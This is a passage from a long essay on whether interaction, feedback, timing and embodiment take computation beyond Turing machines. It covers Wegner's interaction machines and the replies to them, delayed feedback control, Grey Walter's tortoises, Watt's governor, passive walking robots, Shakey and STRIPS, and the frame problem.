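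Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, in *Non-Classical Turing Machines*, sketch how that freedom lets a machine with advice determine whether any program M will halt on an input w, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every case. Let n be the combined length of M and w. Only finitely many pairs of program and input have that combined length, and of those that halt, one runs longest. The advice for n describes that pair. The machine simulates M on w alongside the advice program on its own input, alternating one step of each. If M has not halted by the time the advice program does, say after 900 steps, M will never halt, because no pair of combined length n runs longer than that and then halts.

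The advice string in this proof is short enough to satisfy the size limit, because it only has to describe a program and an input of total length n. But no Turing machine can compute the string for every n. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen themselves note that the proof does not use interaction. The machine gets M and w at the start, as an ordinary Turing machine would, and consults its advice once. Without the advice, the machine could not settle these questions even if it kept its ports.

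The advice is less available than the word "upgrade" suggests. An engineer's upgrades may well follow no computable pattern, but they don't identify the longest-running program of every length. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also show that a machine with advice can simulate a simplified Internet if the advice supplies what the users will do and how long messages will take. They add that the Internet cannot simulate every machine with advice, because it cannot guess the advice. Their model therefore covers networks, but its ability to settle halting questions is no evidence that any network can do so.

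### The replies to Wegner

In the first detailed reply, *Why Church's thesis still holds*, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) argued that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. They wrote that, on the classical definition, interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions, so Church's thesis still holds" (quoted in Ammon, 2009, *Beyond Turing Machines*). "Recursive" here means computable.

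The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow replied to a later article by Wegner and Goldin with *Principles of Problem Solving* (2006), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. He admitted that the original one-tape Turing machine does not model interaction, random-access memory, multiple processors or quantum computation, but said that it can simulate the computational processes of all of them. He takes the Church-Turing thesis to state only that a Turing machine could compute whatever any computation produces, not to explain how computation happens.

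In a comment on Fortnow's post, a reader defending Wegner compared two lawyers. One asks a witness twenty questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, while the other has to write down all twenty beforehand. If the answers are always yes or no, a script covering every possible sequence of answers needs 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^19 questions, or 1,048,575. A computer could print that script before the trial, so choosing the questions is an ordinary computation, which supports Fortnow. But neither the lawyer nor a computer can know which twenty to ask until the witness answers.

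Goldin also joined the discussion and asked how the work could be both wrong, as some critics said, and trivial, as others said. The two complaints are compatible because they concern different claims. The claim that Turing's automatic machine cannot take input during its run is true but trivial, because that ability is easy to add. The claim that a machine with that ability computes functions that Turing's cannot is wrong.

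Scott Aaronson, another theoretical computer scientist, ridicules the claim that input during the run exceeds a Turing machine in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*. He imagines spending a decade arguing that the Church-Turing thesis fails because Turing machines can't toast bread, and proposing a new model with toasting as a basic operation. He grants that the argument would have a point, but an uninteresting one. A Turing machine connected to a toaster can handle the toaster's internal logic, just as one connected to a communication device can handle a conversation. He adds that theorists whose field centres on Turing's notion have spent decades on interactive proofs, multiparty cryptographic protocols, and methods by which computers in a network elect a leader.

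The comparison with toast is imperfect because a message from outside affects what the machine calculates next, and toast does not. The reply still works against Wegner's larger claim, since the message reaches the machine as symbols, which it treats like any others. The toaster example matters more when the subject is robots, and Turing's exception for the bulldozer is important when the task is to move earth.

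### A printer wired to a random source

Wegner's claim is partly true and partly false, as an example shows. A device turns radioactive decay into a stream of 0s and 1s and sends it to a computer. Each digit is assumed to be equally likely to be 0 or 1, and independent of the others. The computer runs Wegner's identity program, which prints each digit as it arrives.

With probability one, the computer prints an endless sequence that no Turing machine could produce without input. Each program that runs without input prints only one sequence. The chance that the first ten digits from the source agree with those of a given program is 1 in 1,024. For the first hundred digits it is about 1 in 10^30, and over an endless run it falls to zero. One can list all the programs, so the chance that the source matches at least one of them is at most the sum of the chances for each, which is also zero.

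Yet the computer only copies its input, so the tenth output is the tenth input. Every output is a computable function of the inputs so far, and a Turing machine that received the same digits would print the same digits. The uncomputable part comes from the input. Wegner is right that an interactive system can produce behaviour that nobody could have calculated beforehand, but it doesn't follow that the system computes more than a Turing machine.

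The random digits also don't provide answers to questions such as whether a program halts. Guesses based on them would be right about half the time, as with a coin. Halting advice is useful because it specifies which programs halt, and a source can be just as uncomputable without being useful for this. No experiment could show that a machine prints an uncomputable sequence, because any actual run ends after finitely many digits, and a program that contains those digits can print them.

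Cockshott and Michaelson use information theory to identify what outside input does contribute. They imagine a computer with an empty disk and a start-up chip that holds 524,288 (2^19) bits. They measure the information in data by the length of the shortest program that would produce the data. Without input, the information on the computer's disk and in its output can never exceed the contents of the chip by more than one bit, however long it runs and however large the disk. This limit is low, since one uncompressed photograph from a phone takes up far more than 524,288 bits. A keyboard or a network connection removes the limit, and they concede that to that extent Wegner's distinction has some practical validity.

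### More functions, a new description, or a mechanism

Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, argue that much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "more powerful". One model can be more powerful than another in the narrow sense that it expresses more functions, or in the broad sense that it describes more of what someone needs to describe. They also think that philosophers should want to know how a computer manages to be interactive at all, and that neither sense covers this.

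The claim that interaction computes more functions is false. Martin and colleagues think it a mistake to read Wegner as making it, and some of his text supports them. In 1996 he accepted that Church's thesis holds for algorithms. But other passages are hard to read as claiming anything less. In 1995 he wrote of going beyond the computable functions, and his 2002 paper with Goldin has interaction solving "a wider class of computational problems". As late as 2012, *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines* stated that interaction machines can accept arbitrary languages. A language here is a set of strings, and a machine accepts it by picking out its members. There are more languages than finite programs, so finite programs can't accept them all, whether or not they interact. A machine that accepted a language beyond the reach of every finite program would have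 to rely, as with advice, on something that no finite program describes.

Interaction does, however, need a different description. For example, one drinks machine might let the customer choose tea or coffee after paying, while another picks the drink at random as the coin drops. Both have the same possible records, a coin followed by tea or a coin followed by coffee, so they are equivalent in a theory that compares machines only by such records, even though only the first lets a customer who wants tea be sure of getting it. Robin Milner, who introduced the concept of interaction into computer science in the 1970s, developed a stricter test called bisimilarity. Two systems pass it only if, at every stage, each can match whatever the other can do next. Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg (2013) object that persistent and interactive Turing machines get their input and output through an "ad hoc"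 facility, and they propose a machine in which interaction is a separate component.

Even Aaronson agreed, in the comments under his post, that Turing machines don't satisfactorily capture some fundamental aspects of computation. He wanted people to say so without attacking the Church-Turing thesis. A better description can be very useful to an engineer who has to prove that two programs will never block each other, but it doesn't let the programs compute anything more. According to Martin and colleagues, one of Milner's later formalisms for interactive systems has exactly the expressive power of Turing machines.

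Their own claim, that interaction needs an account of mechanisms, also holds up. An interactive Turing machine is defined as reading a symbol from a port at each step, and the definition doesn't cover how the symbol got there. A real computer has to wait for data, detect it and suspend other work. It can check the port at regular intervals, or a signal from outside can interrupt the processor, which then saves its place, handles the new data and returns to what it was doing. The two arrangements are identical in the formal model, though a user may well notice if the computer checks too rarely. Martin and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, of a Turing machine built of steel and rubber whose worn head tears the paper as it reads. Its table of rules is correct, but nobody could tell from the table that the machine is about to fail.

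They write that, as far as they know, nobody has yet given a full account of this kind for interactive computers. Engineers have been building computers with interrupts since the 1950s, so the lack of a philosophical explanation does not prevent people from building interactive machines, intelligent or otherwise.

### What this means for machine intelligence

Ammon argues that a "creative" system, which builds new functions by interacting with its environment, can compute functions that no Turing machine can. The argument starts from a sound proof that no Turing machine can list all the computable functions on the whole numbers. Given any list that a Turing machine produces, one can define a new function g whose value at n is one more than the nth function's value at n. If the first three functions on the list give 4, 0 and 7 at 1, 2 and 3 respectively, then g gives 5, 1 and 8, so it differs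 from each of them. But g is itself computable, as Ammon says, and so is every further function that the system might add in this way. An ordinary program can also compute a function missing from a given list, so doing this does not show that the system can compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

Wegner used interaction to defend machine intelligence. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that physics contains uncomputable processes and that computers therefore fall short of minds. Wegner agreed that Turing machines cannot model the real world, but he argued that interaction machines can, so Penrose's pessimism about machines does not follow. This answer fails if interaction adds no functions to those a Turing machine can compute. If some process in the brain obeys an uncomputable law, a digital machine could reproduce its results only if it were connected to a process of the same kind,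 which would supply the advice. Whether such a law exists is a question about physics, and neither driving home nor the chess machine is evidence either way.

Wegner's proposal for the Turing test has a different weakness. He suggested that a machine with hidden access to experts could pass where a closed one would fail, and he found it plausible to call this thinking. The chess machine also has hidden access to an expert, yet it would be odd to call it a chess master. Being able to consult a library does give a machine an advantage, as it does a student in an open-book exam, but judging a connected machine's intelligence requires knowing how much of the work is done elsewhere.

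This applies to people as well as machines. A person shut in a car with painted windows can't drive home either, and a person who has never seen today's traffic can't deduce it. The classical theory's omission of input during the run is therefore no reason to expect that a digital computer with sensors will fall short of human intelligence, or that sensors will let it exceed the limits that Turing proved. A camera gives a computer information that it could not have worked out for itself, and the benefit depends on which information arrives and whether it arrives soon enough to use.

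## Time, delay and the physics of bodies

Information that arrives late can be worse than none. Someone in a cold shower with a long pipe turns up the heat, feels no change, turns it up again, and gets scalded a few seconds later. Each turn suited the water the person could feel, but not the water already in the pipe. The 1936 theory does not include deadlines, so it cannot describe this kind of mistake.

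### One rule with two delays

The simplest equation for the problem is

x'(t) = −k x(t − d)

Suppose x is the distance in centimetres from a robot's target to its hand, positive to the right and negative to the left, and x'(t) is the hand's velocity at time t. The controller multiplies the distance from d seconds ago by −k. The minus sign sends the hand back towards the target, and k sets the strength of the correction.

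With k at 10 per second, a measured error of 1 cm sends the hand back at 10 cm per second. Suppose the hand is held 1 cm to the right of the target and released at time 0. If the delay is 0.1 seconds, the hand reaches the target after 0.1 seconds, but the latest measurement is still 1 cm to the right, so the hand keeps moving left. It turns round at 0.2 seconds, 0.5 cm to the left of the target. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it overshoots three times as far.

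| Turning point | Delay of 0.1 s | Delay of 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 cm right | 1 cm right |
| First | 0.5 cm left, at 0.20 s | 1.5 cm left, at 0.30 s |
| Second | 0.24 cm right, at 0.43 s | 2.1 cm right, at 0.68 s |
| Third | 0.11 cm left, at 0.67 s | 2.9 cm left, at 1.05 s |

The swings die away with the shorter delay, but with the longer one they grow until the hand hits something. Yet both controllers compute the same function, since each correctly multiplies its input by −10.

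At the boundary between settling and growing swings, the hand swings by a constant amount, as in x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt), and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωd). If the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωd = π/2, the right side becomes −k sin(ωt), and the two sides match when ω = k. The boundary is therefore at kd = π/2, or about 1.57, and the swings grow if kd is any larger. For k = 10, the hand settles only if the delay is shorter than about 0.157 seconds.

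A slow computer can still control the hand if it corrects more gently. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and k reduced to 5, kd is 1, as it was with the shorter delay, and the swings die away in the same pattern but take twice as long. Software can also help by keeping a record of its own commands. With the longer delay and the original k, the latest measurement 0.1 seconds after the release shows the hand 1 cm to the right of the target, but the controller has since moved it 1 cm back. The program could calculate from its record that the hand is on target. It could not allow for a knock in the last 0.2 seconds, because no measurement of the knock would have arrived.

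Calculation is only part of the delay. If a camera takes 0.03 seconds to deliver a picture and a motor takes 0.05 seconds to respond, d cannot fall below 0.08 seconds, however fast the computer is. With this rule, k must stay below about 20 per second. A more intelligent program might predict better, but it would still receive each picture 0.03 seconds late.

### Feedback and Grey Walter's tortoises

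Engineers dealt with such swings long before anyone wrote a computer program. A governor keeps an engine's speed steady by adjusting its supply of steam or fuel. If it is too sensitive, it overcorrects, and the speed keeps rising and falling around the intended value. Engineers call this "hunting" (CodeCogs, *Engine Governors*).

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener based a general science on feedback, in which the results of an action guide the next one. He called the science cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman", in a 1948 book of that name. Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. He compared the swings of a badly adjusted control system with a tremor that follows injury to the cerebellum, in which a patient reaching for something overshoots first to one side and then to the other.

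In 1949 some British cyberneticians formed a dining club, the Ratio Club. Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* quotes the invitation, which said the club was for "people who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Its founder had worked on control mechanisms for gun turrets. In December 1950 Turing gave the club a talk about educating a digital computer. He soon joined, so the members included both people who built control devices and the man who had analysed calculation.

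Another member, the physiologist William Grey Walter, built small wheeled robots from war-surplus and old alarm clock parts. Each "tortoise" had two valves, two relays, two condensers, two motors and a sensor for light or touch. Boden considers this equivalent to two nerve cells. A photoelectric cell turned with the steering, so the tortoise scanned its surroundings as it steered. The level of light set the speed of both motors.

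| Light on the cell | Drive motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate | full speed | off |
| Strong | full speed | half speed |

In the dark, the tortoise crept about while its cell scanned round. When the cell picked up a moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the drive motor took the tortoise towards it. If the light became too strong, the steering motor started again, and another, perhaps weaker, light might then attract the tortoise. Its shell was also a switch. When it touched a wall or someone's finger, it closed a circuit and the tortoise backed away.

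Each tortoise carried a small lamp, which led to behaviour that is hard to predict from the table. In front of a mirror, a tortoise approached the reflection of its own lamp, bumped into the glass, backed off, and approached again. Two tortoises behaved the same way towards each other. A tortoise placed between two equally attractive lights did not get stuck, because its cell always reached one of them first. Grey Walter counted this as a modest kind of free will. He also built a learning circuit, CORA, and connected it to a tortoise's circuitry. A tortoise with this circuit and a microphone would learn to come to a whistle if someone repeatedly blew it just before a flash of light.

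The table of motor speeds is the function f of the perception-action loop, and it has only three rows. The dance also depends on the mirror, the lamp and the floor, which belong to g and h. An observer who attributed the dance to the tortoise's curiosity about its reflection would be wrong about its cause. But the experiment doesn't show that three rows are enough for harder tasks. A tortoise could not go back for something it had passed the day before, because it kept no record of where it had been.

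Most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys for nearly thirty years. Boden blames this partly on the publicity. Crowds saw one at the 1951 Festival of Britain, and at a scientific meeting a tortoise caused great amusement by chasing women's legs, presumably because their nylon stockings reflected the light. Grey Walter also never wrote a full account of the theory. In a manuscript from about 1961, he explained how a tortoise uses four reflexes, some of which override others, to get around an obstacle between it and a light. Brooks later used a similar plan for his robots.

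### Sloman's two strands

In *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (2002) argues that computers came from two long lines of development, one of machines that automate physical processes and the other of machines that perform abstract operations such as arithmetic. The first line includes clocks, steam-engine governors, weaving machines and the Hollerith machines that processed census data, and Sloman thinks it is as much a part of AI's ancestry as calculation.

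Sloman distinguishes between a machine's need for energy and its need for information. In a loom controlled by punched cards, for example, the weaver supplies the force and the holes in the cards determine which threads rise. He also distinguishes "ballistic" control, which starts a movement and then leaves it alone, from "online" control, which adjusts the movement along the way. Throwing a ball is ballistic once the ball leaves the hand, while catching one is online. Software engineers use such distinctions constantly, though they rarely spell them out, and he finds that the distinctions owe almost nothing to the theory of Turing machines.

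An earlier paper, Sloman's *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996), gives a more philosophical reason. Sloman holds that computation is well defined only as whatever a Turing machine or its equivalent can generate, and that many computations in this sense are not processes. A printed list of the steps by which a machine adds one and one has all the right structure, but nothing is happening on the page. He thinks that explaining a mind also requires the notion of a machine, whose parts cause changes in one another. He also thinks that causal loops through the environment help determine what a system's internal states refer to, though never completely.

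The history supports Sloman's claim about ancestry, but "irrelevance" is too strong. Turing's universal machine explains why the same kind of chip can run an engine governor or a chess program, depending only on what is in its memory. None of the purely mechanical devices in the other line could do that. Ancestry is also weak evidence about what intelligence needs, since a field can outgrow its origins, as chemistry did with the parts of alchemy it no longer uses.

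Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*, develop Sloman's argument for cognitive science. They accept the Church-Turing thesis and deny that any system computes functions beyond it. But they list seven features that, in their view, let a system express more than a Turing machine can, including interaction, true randomness, richer input and operation in real time. A Turing machine has only "sequential time", in which one can count steps but not seconds. An ordinary computer has a clock, so it can distinguish a double click from two single clicks. Petters and Jung compare the thesis to a rule that all bricks are equivalent, which would not imply that all houses are equivalent.

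Petters and Jung's double click is a good example, but it proves less than they want. Given a list of clicks and the time of each, a Turing machine can pick out every double click. It can't do this from the order of the clicks alone, and nothing in its definition ensures that it finishes soon enough for the user. Petters and Jung call the complexity of real systems "irreducible". That is fair if they mean that the number of steps does not determine how long they take, and they concede that a Turing machine could simulate each elementary step. A clock adds timing information and a deadline, and engineers can supply both.

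### Watt's governor as a model of the mind

The philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned whether thinking is computation at all. His main example, in papers from 1992 onwards, was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The balls drop as the engine slows, and the valve opens.

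If θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω is the engine's speed, van Gelder's equation for the arms is

θ'' = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ'

Here θ' is how fast the angle is changing, and θ'' is how fast that rate is changing. The gearing sets n, g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right describes the spin throwing the arms outwards, the second describes gravity pulling them down, and the third describes friction damping their movement. The arms come to rest where cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). Arms 30 cm long hang at about 48 degrees when the spindle makes 67 turns a minute, and at about 59 degrees at 76 turns. A second equation, which differs from engine to engine, gives the effect of the valve on ω. The speed of the engine and the angle of the arms thus affect each other, a relation that van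 Gelder called coupling.

For contrast, he designed a governor that works by calculation. Wheeler (1993) sets out its cycle in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*. The device measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure required, calculates how far to turn the valve, and turns it. Then it starts again.

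| | Governor that calculates | Watt's governor |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | separate devices to measure, calculate and adjust, and one to keep the steps in order | spindle, arms and valve, which move together |
| Representations | figures that stand for speed and pressure | none, according to van Gelder |
| Order of work | measures, then calculates, then acts | all at the same time |
| Timing | depends on the length of its cycle | follows the engine |
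| Natural description | a list of instructions | differential equations |

Van Gelder thought that people and animals might be more like Watt's governor, because they too deal continuously with changing surroundings. He anticipated the objection that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, and replied that it doesn't, because the arms also control the speed and because angle and speed match only when the engine is running steadily. If the spindle suddenly goes from 67 turns a minute to 76, the arms still hang at 48 degrees for a moment, and the governor is most needed at such moments.

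One reply is that digital controllers now do the same job. In *A Digital Control Algorithm for Diesel Engine Governing*, Garvey (1985) tested a microprocessor that controlled the speed of a 125-kilowatt diesel generator running at 1,800 revolutions a minute. Its speed sensor needed a resolution of 12 to 14 bits (4,096 to 16,384 levels), because coarser rounding made the fuel control jitter even at a steady speed. Garvey also gave a criterion for how often the controller should take readings. A device that measures, calculates and acts in turn can therefore govern an engine if it repeats the cycle often enough.

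Wheeler, who sided with van Gelder, answers that nobody denied this, since the claim was only that Watt's device does not compute. That reply preserves the claim about the governor but weakens the inference from the governor to the mind. If both kinds of device can hold an engine steady, the fact that an animal copes with a changing world doesn't show which kind is in its head. A governor that works continuously is still subject to delay, because its arms are heavy and take time to move. Mechanical governors can also swing back and forth around the target speed, and CodeCogs notes that one with unlimited sensitivity would always move to one extreme or the other.

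The philosopher William Bechtel replied differently in 1998, arguing that the arms do represent the speed. He used the AI pioneer Allen Newell's definition: X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour thereby depends on Y. The valve responds to the angle of the arms, and through the angle it depends on the speed of the engine, so the angle designates the speed. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) is a blog post by a researcher who had long liked van Gelder's argument but found Bechtel's reply largely persuasive.

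Neither of van Gelder's reasons prevents the governor's arms from representing the engine's speed. The thermometer in a thermostat lags behind changes in temperature and also helps to control them, yet people accept that its reading represents how warm the room is. But Newell's definition is so broad that meeting it shows little. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* points out that patterns in light and sound outside an animal's body also meet it, since they guide the animal's behaviour towards the things that produced them. Those who say that minds need representations usually mean something that can stand for an absent object, as a memory of a house does, whereas a governor's arms cannot stand for the speed the engine will have tomorrow.

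Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objects to van Gelder's comparison because nothing settles which systems are relevantly similar to a governor, whereas Turing's machine defines an exact class of systems. He adds that van Gelder used "computation" to mean the manipulation of symbols, although researchers who model the mind with neural networks also call their work computational. Van Gelder denied that the governor has representations but allowed that people have them, in forms such as the paths a system follows through its possible states. Eliasmith asks why, if representations can take so many forms, the governor should not have them too.

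The general claim has the same problem with definitions. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) sums it up as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems." If a dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, a Turing machine is one too, and the claim excludes nothing. If the term covers only systems that change continuously, the claim might be true of brains, but it needs evidence from brains. The paper rightly concludes that it will take long empirical research to show how far cognitive systems are dynamical. Watt's governor does establish that a physical coupling can replace a series of calculations in at least one task, and the same is partly true of walking.

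### Walking without a controller

Toys that walk down a ramp with no motor go back at least to 1888. The 1938 "Wilson Walkie" had two stiff legs and curved feet, and waddled like a penguin. In the late 1980s Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer, took up the idea, following the example of the Wright brothers, who mastered gliders before they added an engine. His best machine had knees and a gait strikingly like a person's, with four legs that moved as an inner and an outer pair so that it couldn't fall sideways. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first such machine with only two legs that was free to move in all three dimensions.

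These machines consist of rigid parts and free hinges. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, the foot hits the ground, and the other leg swings. The machines lose most of their energy when their feet hit the ground, and walking downhill replaces it. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004), in *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, point out that the slope therefore measures the energy used per unit of weight and distance. A machine that needs a drop of 5 cm for every metre of ground uses mechanical energy equal to 0.05 of its weight times the distance.

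Three universities set out to show that gravity was not essential as a power source by building robots that walk on level ground with a little added power. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) compared these robots with people and with Honda's Asimo, then the state of the art, by dividing the energy each used by the product of its weight and the distance it walked. The Cornell robot weighed about 127 newtons (13 kg), walked at 0.4 metres a second and used 11 watts, which gives 11 / (127 × 0.4), or about 0.2. A separate mechanical figure counts only the work that muscles or motors do on the joints.

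| Walker | All energy | Mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | about 0.02 (estimate) |
| Asimo | 3.2 (estimate) | 1.6 (estimate) |

The Cornell robot thus used about as much energy for its weight as a person does, and about a sixteenth as much as Asimo. Andy Ruina, who worked on it, told Scientific American that in other robots "the motors are fighting themselves". The other two robots also had efficient legs, but their totals, which Collins and colleagues report in a supplement, exceed Asimo's. The Delft robot lost most of its energy in reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot was light and slow and carried a computer that used a lot of power.

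Asimo's computer constantly monitored and controlled the angle of every joint, whereas the Cornell robot used a program of 68 lines. While the left leg swings, all the motors are off, and a latch locks the knee when the leg straightens. When switches under the left foot detect the ground, the program releases a spring that pushes off with the right ankle. A small motor then rewinds the spring, another latch frees the right knee, and the legs swap roles. The program is a finite-state machine, like the control of a Turing machine without a tape, and it receives about 20 bits of information per step. The robot combines a list of instructions with a pair of pendulums, which van Gelder had presented as rivals.

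### Whether the legs compute

Some roboticists call what such legs do "morphological computation", meaning computation by the shape and material of a body. The term is appealing because Asimo's program had to compute a path for each swinging leg and the Cornell robot's program does not, so the Cornell robot's legs seem to compute it instead.

But saving someone a calculation is different from performing it. A swinging leg follows an equation, but so does a falling stone, and the stone isn't calculating. Wheeler similarly says of Watt's governor that physically implementing some mathematical function is far too weak a notion of computation to explain thinking. The leg contributes a physical effect, as a hand does when it closes on a ball. A leg would be computing in the ordinary sense if engineers encoded a question in the way they shook one end of it and read the answer from the way it bent.

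The phrase means something more specific than that physics helps, because one can measure how much sensing, programming and practice a body saves. The MIT robot learned to walk on level ground in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, by making small random changes to 35 numbers in its controller and keeping track of which ones helped. Earlier two-legged robots had needed preprogrammed movements or an impractical number of simulated trials. Collins and colleagues credit the difference to a body that could walk down a ramp before it had learned anything. They compared robots that also differed in learning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the body. An experiment could do so by testing different legs with the same learning method.

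The savings also apply to a narrow task. Even at its best, the Cornell robot walked in only about 30% of attempts. It failed mostly because the person launching it had not given it the right start, and only one of the foot shapes the builders tried worked. In BioEd Online's *Robots toddle along with human efficiency*, Ruina concedes that the Cornell and Delft robots could only go forwards and that it would be hard to make them versatile while keeping them efficient.

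The Cornell team also had trouble with timing. In theory, pushing off just before the other heel lands takes about a quarter of the energy of pushing off just after. They designed the robot to push off early, but this needed a stronger push, and small timing errors upset the gait more than the simple program could correct. They settled for the late push, which used more energy but worked with a cruder controller.

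## Acting from a stored model or from the situation at hand

The Cornell walking robot kept no record of the room it was in, and it could not have fetched anything from the next room. A robot that runs errands needs information about doors, boxes and people. It can store that information and act on what it has stored, or it can look again whenever it needs to know something. From the late 1960s to the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about how much intelligent behaviour each method could produce.

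### Shakey and a two-step plan

The Stanford Research Institute developed a robot called Shakey between 1966 and 1972. According to the Computer History Museum, it was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It had two driven wheels, a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to a large computer. The project's reports, collected in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), show how much the researchers simplified the robot's surroundings. They painted the boxes and wedges plain red, grey or white, lit the rooms evenly to remove shadows, and chose floor tiles without visible markings. Even so, the texture of the tiles set off false alarms in a program that checked for obstacles.

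Shakey's design is known as sense-model-plan-act. Programs worked out where things were from camera pictures and entered the positions in a model of the world. The model was a list of statements in logic, recording facts such as which room a box was in and which doors joined which rooms. One experiment began with 170 statements. A planner then searched for a series of actions that would achieve a goal in the model, and the robot carried them out.

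The planner was STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. In one of Nilsson's examples, a robot in room 1 has to fetch a box from room 2, and door 1 joins the two rooms. STRIPS has two "operators", which are descriptions of actions.

| Operator | What must be true first | Statements deleted | Statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from one room to another | the robot is in the first room, and the door joins the two | the robot's old room | the robot is in the second room |
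| Push a box through a door from one room to another | the robot and the box are in the first room, and the door joins the two | the old rooms of both | the robot and the box are in the second room |

The goal is for a box to be in room 1. STRIPS tries to prove from the model that the box is already there, and fails. It then searches for an operator whose added statements would complete the proof, and finds pushing the box through door 1 into room 1. But the robot must be in room 2 to push the box, so getting there becomes a new goal. The robot can achieve this immediately by going through door 1.

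| Stage | Robot | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | room 1 | room 2 |
| After "go through door 1 from room 1 to room 2" | room 2 | room 2 |
| After "push the box through door 1 from room 2 to room 1" | room 1 | room 1 |

All of this took place in the model, before Shakey moved. A separate program, PLANEX, then carried out the plan, checking the model after each action to choose the next one. It could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary. In one experiment, Shakey had to block a doorway with a particular box. The researchers put another box, which was not in the model, in front of a door on its route. A camera program detected that the path was blocked and added the new box to the model. PLANEX then found that the same general plan would work with a route through a different room.

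Shakey therefore did more than follow a fixed list with its camera off, but it took pictures only when certain routines called for them. In that experiment, its model listed the contents of every room but one as known, and Shakey checked its path with the camera only in the unknown room. In the other rooms, it would have found a misplaced box by bumping into it. Shakey was also slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that on a very good day it could form and carry out a plan over a period of hours.

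### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a difficulty in describing actions in logic, which they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

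One solution is to add statements, called frame axioms, that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. Because most actions leave most properties unchanged, a robot with 50 possible actions and 200 properties to track would need almost 10,000 of these axioms.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, got round this with the convention that an operator lists only what it changes, and everything else in the model stays as it was. A separate procedure, outside the logic, applies this convention when it updates the model. The procedure also covers statements that follow from others. For example, a statement that two boxes are next to each other depends on the position of each box, so the program discards it once either position changes.

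Researchers found the convention harder to express in logic. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But the rule that things stay the same unless there is evidence of a change has to allow for exceptions nobody has thought of yet, such as an object changing color because it was moved into a pot of paint. Logicians developed new systems that allow such exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes this narrow version of the frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

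### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for a wider problem. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces it with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can label implications as irrelevant, and it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

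STRIPS's convention doesn't help here, because somebody has to decide in advance what each operator changes. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update the positions of the cup and any spoon in it. Which changes matter also depends on the task. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot making tea needs to register that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to register that the shelf underneath is now bare. Finding facts quickly isn't enough either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody has to think of searching for those two words. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the problem of explaining how a system without magic can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context.

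Some people take the wider problem as a reason why machines cannot think. Dennett disagrees, because people also have to judge what is relevant, and anyone who thinks that brains work by physical processes has to explain how they do it. People also get it wrong, as when they lock their keys in the car. The problem does count heavily against programs that store a great many separate sentences and check them one by one. Today's language models don't work that way. When asked about the wagon, they readily mention the bomb, though Dennett's story is so well known that it was probably in their training data. Their success with less familiar cases is better evidence that a machine can learn what is relevant without explicit rules, but it doesn't explain how.

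### Brooks's layers

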